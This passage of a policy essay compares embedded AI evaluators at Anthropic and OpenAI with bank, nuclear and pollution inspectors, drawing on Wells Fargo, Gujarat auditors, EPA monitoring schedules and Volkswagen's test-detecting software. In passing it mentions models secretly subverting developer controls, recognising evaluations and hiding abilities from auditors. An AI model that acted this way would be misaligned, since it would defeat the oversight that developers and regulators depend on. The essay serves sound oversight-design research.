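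Wells Fargo had such a team, reportedly of about 60 people, while employees across the country opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Managers had set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, including $35 million to the OCC, and said it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. It estimated at the time that staff might have opened about two million unauthorised accounts.

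The OCC examined its own failure in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). By January 2010 its examiners already knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees manipulating the bank's incentive schemes. When the examiner in charge asked the head of the responsible division why there were so many, she replied that the bank's culture encouraged staff to complain and that the bank investigated the complaints properly.

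The review found no record that the examiners tested this answer, looked for the root cause or made the bank commission an independent investigation. Since at least 2005, the bank's board had received regular reports showing that sales misconduct was a leading cause of internal complaints and dismissals. The review concluded that the OCC had not acted in time or effectively. The fine came more than six and a half years after the 2010 conversation. In between, the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

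The team already had 700 reports, so a sampling formula would not have helped. It could have drawn 50 at random, interviewed the complainants and checked the accounts they mentioned. If even 10% of the complaints described real misconduct, the sample would have had a 99% chance of including at least one such case. Inspectors of AI companies need a rule for this situation, such as a duty to check any reassuring explanation against records prepared by someone other than the person who gave it.

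### Capture and staffing

Inspectors who spend years with a company's staff can come to see problems the way the company does. Economists and lawyers call this capture, and it doesn't require bribery. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

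The usual remedies are rotation, bans on owning shares in the company and limits on working there afterwards. The NRC also sends supervisors to check that resident inspectors remain objective. These measures remove some temptations, but rotation did not prevent the failure at Wells Fargo. Rotation may even hurt if a new examiner inherits a file in which the previous one marked a question as answered. The OCC later reviewed sales practices at other large banks, which let examiners compare one bank's explanations with its competitors' records.

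Embedded AI evaluators have closer ties to the industry than these rules would allow. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw. The disclosure helps readers judge METR's reports but does not make METR more independent.

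Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies. Anthropic is paying Accenture, which is to carry out evaluations through its AI business, Faculty, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such relationships. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire refused. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The nonprofits still depend on the companies for access, and the companies could decline to invite them back after a harsh report.

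Nuclear and bank regulators also get most of their money from the industries they supervise, but the government sets the fees and chooses the inspectors, so a plant cannot withhold the fee or hire a friendlier inspector. Licensed AI developers could pay for their inspectors in the same way, which would also help with staffing.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees. If 5% of employees had known about a particular violation, fifteen randomly chosen interviewees would have had a 54% chance of including at least one who knew. METR was not looking for violations, but an inspector who was would need more interviews than that.

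Small teams can still find serious problems. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither exercise shows how many vulnerabilities remained.

### Secrecy and security

The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. To prevent this, they have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for staff to speak freely, and the ban would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

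Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted redaction as their remedy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test of this remedy, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

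Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster and increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator with suitable security. A second evaluator could also read the full file and report whether it supports the first one's conclusions.

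Older inspection regimes differ in how much they publish. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, apart from those on security, so local residents and journalists can read the findings. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, partly because a bad one could cause customers to withdraw their money. Outsiders therefore could not see what the OCC's examiners knew about Wells Fargo in 2010.

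Evaluators are also a target for attackers who want a developer's secrets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators company-controlled equipment. This reduces the risk of a leak through the evaluator's own systems, but it may also let the company see which files the evaluator opens. A dishonest developer could use that to learn which violation the evaluator was close to finding.

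Employees who talk to evaluators also take a risk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the approved interviews will produce less evidence, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

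### A contract or a legal power

An embedded evaluator works under an agreement with the developer. An inspector has powers that the developer cannot negotiate away.

| | Embedded AI evaluator | Nuclear resident or bank examiner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the person | The developer chooses the organisation, and OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff | The government |
| Source of access | Agreement | Law |
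| If the company refuses access | The evaluator can complain and, usually, publish the refusal | The company faces legal penalties |
| If the evaluator finds a violation | The evaluator reports it | The agency can fine the company or restrict its operations |
| Who can end the arrangement | The developer, or the agreement expires | The government |

At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to executives and to the board's safety committee, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. If a refusal concerned a licence condition, an inspector could treat the refusal itself as a violation. The FRONTIER Act would partly protect private evaluators against refusals by imposing daily fines on developers that denied them access. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give a government department access to a developer's infrastructure.

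California instead sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce documents and witnesses, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit starts after the events and can take years.

Legal powers are also of limited use without a clear standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone can prove true or false. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can look up how long a pump may be out of service, but nobody has written an equally precise limit for how often a model may try to deceive its developer.

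Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' specific safety claims, and Apollo's pilot with OpenAI takes this approach. One of the four claims in the pilot is that, during internal use, models have not attempted subversion, meaning secretly working against the developer's controls. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but to support it Apollo would need to know what share of internal use the records cover and how often the monitors miss an attempt.

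Cotra's objection is much weaker for a licence's simpler conditions. An inspector can already check whether a filter was on, whether a test took place before employees used a model, or who closed an alert. Embedded evaluators could try out these checks now, while lawmakers decide on an inspector's powers. The Wells Fargo case suggests that when a company explains away a warning, the evaluator or inspector should have to record how they tested the explanation, and someone outside the resident team should read that record.

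## What pollution permits show about audits and continuous monitors

The arrangements for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are only months old, so nobody has measured whether they change what the companies do. Regulators have licensed pollution for much longer. Factories and car makers need official permission that depends on staying below emission limits, and regulators have tried audits, scheduled measurements and continuous monitors. In several cases, researchers had measurements that the permit holder could not influence, so they could compare the official record with the actual pollution.

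### Gujarat's auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

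Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
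- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

For each pollutant, the researchers measured accuracy as

d = (a − b) / σ

where a is the auditor's reading, b the repeated reading, and σ the standard deviation of the repeated readings. A negative d means that the auditor reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged d across pollutants and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

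Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
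| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms inspected plants under both the old and new rules, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

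The effect on pollution was smaller. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, but the rise in compliance from 57% to 60% could be due to chance. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the board rarely took severe action against plants slightly above the limit, which left them little reason to cut pollution even when audits were more honest. The board threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

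The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the client neither chooses nor pays them and someone else repeats their work. It does not show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all auditors in the reformed group became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people repeating the readings started colluding with the auditors.

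### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. American air monitoring was even more predictable. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days and published the dates a year ahead. The EPA estimated in 1993 that measuring every six days cost about $21,000 per site per year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement.

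Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate daily pollution from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites that monitored the air once every six days. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but tracked pollutants without a legal limit. The gap disappeared when a monitoring site closed.

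If ground-level pollution also differed by 1.6% between measured and unmeasured days, the official record would understate the true average by about 1.3%, since five days in six went unmeasured. The annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre, so a county with a true average of 15.1 would have recorded 14.9 and passed. The gap between measured and unmeasured days was over 7% when the previous month's level had been above the limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. An average over all periods therefore hides most of the cheating, which happened mainly when a county risked a penalty.

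Zou could not identify everyone responsible, but local governments, which faced penalties if their county exceeded the limit, may have been partly responsible. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when monitoring was scheduled. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it probably explains a small part of the gap.

The evidence that people respond to a published schedule is strong, because little else follows a six-day cycle. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at some of them. More frequent checks may therefore remove much of the problem. Random dates would address it more directly, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because random dates would have cost more to administer.

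### Volkswagen's laboratory test

Car makers in the United States also need a kind of licence. Federal law prohibits selling cars without a valid certificate of conformity, according to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. To get one, a manufacturer has to show that its cars meet the emission limits in a standard laboratory test, with the car on rollers.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used clues including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving.

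The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the tests that exposed this fraud because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. West Virginia University tested three diesel cars sold in the United States, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

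The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In the California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The third car met the limit on the road except in the hills, so road conditions and instruments alone could not explain the other two cars' high readings.

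The report did not name the manufacturers and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, seven months after the report, but its engineers did not admit the cheating to the California regulator until September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were involved, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. A week after its first violation notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced it would screen cars for software used to cheat on emissions tests.

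This case proves that a product can pass an official test for years while breaking the limit in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how common this is. A gap between laboratory and road results also doesn't prove fraud, since IIASA (2017), an international research institute, lists engine calibration, equipment failure and poor maintenance among the other possible causes. The road test gave regulators a reason to demand an explanation, but they needed more than a year to get the true one.

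### Monitors that never stop

A continuous emissions monitor measures the gas in a chimney day and night, so the operator has no unmonitored day to exploit. Large American power plants have had to use these monitors since the 1990s under the programme that limits sulphur dioxide. The plant owns and runs the monitor, while the EPA sets the rules for calibrating it and receives hourly data. The plant must check the monitor daily against gases of known concentration and periodically compare its readings with a separate measurement.

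The programme also penalises bad and missing readings. A plant must give up one allowance for every ton it emits and pay an automatic fine for each ton it cannot cover. If the monitor stops working, the plant must fill the gap with emissions estimates that get higher as more data go missing. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell steeply under this programme, but the monitors and the limit were introduced together, so the fall does not show what the monitors would have achieved alone.

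Gujarat provides better evidence. After the audit experiment, the researchers and the state's pollution board introduced India's first standards for continuous monitors in 2013, according to the University of Chicago. They then tested the monitors at 373 plants in Surat. EPIC's *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) Emissions Trading Scheme* explains that a lottery decided which plants would install them first and the readings went to the board in real time. International Growth Centre's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports a preliminary finding that regulators have to plan for implementation problems during the transition.

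*Benefits and Costs of Emissions Trading* (2022) describes a later trial that put a price on monitored emissions. After 317 plants in and around Surat installed monitors, 162 of them joined a market in pollution permits and the other 155 stayed under the old rules. Each plant in the market needed permits to cover its emissions and could sell any it did not use. Under the old rules, a high reading cost a plant money only if an official decided to act on it.

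Plants in India's first pollution market had 30% lower emissions and 11% lower compliance costs, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions by 30 compliance costs by 11* (2025). Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work* reports 99% compliance among the plants. Before the market, around 30% of firms exceeded the national standard, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth*.

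Because the regulator chose the plants for the market at random, this is strong evidence that monitors achieve much more when every reading has a financial consequence. The trial could not test whether monitors have any effect without that consequence, because every plant had a monitor.

Monitors can also shut down at times that suit their operators. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments' air monitors tended to shut down when those governments were warning residents about bad air. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Replacing missing readings with pessimistic estimates, as power plants are required to do, would remove most of the benefit of such a shutdown.

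Hiring an outside firm to run the monitor does not fully solve the problem either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities whose monitoring stations are run by firms the cities did not choose. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. The firm may have been returning a favour. An authority that assigns auditors or monitoring firms should therefore restrict what else the inspected party can buy from them.

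### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, and both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act keep that arrangement for AI. Their evidence about auditors hired this way therefore probably applies well to AI.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI licences, because it depends on a second person repeating the measurement and getting nearly the same number. This is possible for only some of the conditions a licence might contain.

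| Licence condition | What the verifier measures | Possible second measurement | Match with pollution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute stays below a limit | Number of operations | Cloud records, electricity use, re-execution | Closest |
| A filter is always on | Hours with the filter off | Test requests, recomputed traffic | Close |
| A safety test takes place before staff use a model | Dates and test records | Committed logs, interviews | Partial |
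| The model cannot help to build a weapon | No agreed unit | Tests by another team | Poor |
| The model does not deceive its developer | No agreed unit | Tests by another team, which the model may recognise | Poorest |

Compute is the closest match to emissions because it is a physical quantity with an agreed unit. A chimney monitor measures the gas directly, but no comparable meter for training compute is in routine use, so a verifier has to estimate it, mostly from the developer's own records. Network taps or secure chips might eventually provide such a meter.

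The accuracy formula from Gujarat doesn't work for capabilities. Suppose one evaluator finds that a model breaks into a test server in 20% of attempts, and another finds 35%. The first may have hidden something, or the second may have given the model better tools. A regulator that cut the first evaluator's pay could be punishing an honest report. It would need a standard test procedure before it could treat the difference as an error, and it would have to revise that procedure regularly as models and tools improve.

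A regulator could instead test auditors with violations it created. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could give an auditor a model trained to hide a particular ability, or a log with a known gap. This would test whether the auditor can find and report that kind of problem. It would not test whether the auditor would find a kind nobody had thought of.

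Repeating 20% of audits also deters less when there are few of them. In Gujarat, if each visit had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified readings on ten visits would have had an 89% chance of at least one repeat. An auditor with one AI client and one report a year would face a 20% chance. The regulator should therefore repeat part of every AI audit, not all of one in five. It might also assign the same auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work where learning about a client is expensive.

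The small number of developers also makes the results harder to measure. Even with 473 plants, the Gujarat experiment could not show whether the share of readings within the limit had really risen. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so no experiment that compares companies could reliably detect an effect of that size. A regulator could still randomise within a company, for example by randomly choosing which filter checks to announce, and compare how often the filter is off at announced and unannounced checks.

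Outsiders also have far fewer ways to measure AI independently than to measure pollution. A satellite can observe the air over any county, and the engineers in West Virginia could put their instruments in cars that anyone could buy. A researcher can likewise buy access to a public AI model, but a similar test of a model used only inside the company that developed it would depend on that company's records.

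Pollution and AI violations also differ in how they cause harm. Damage from particles builds up with the amount people breathe, so a 30% cut in emissions is a large benefit even if some plants still break the rules. Some AI violations, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, could do most of their damage in a single event. If an authority prevented 30% of such releases, no one could recall the weights published in the other 70%.
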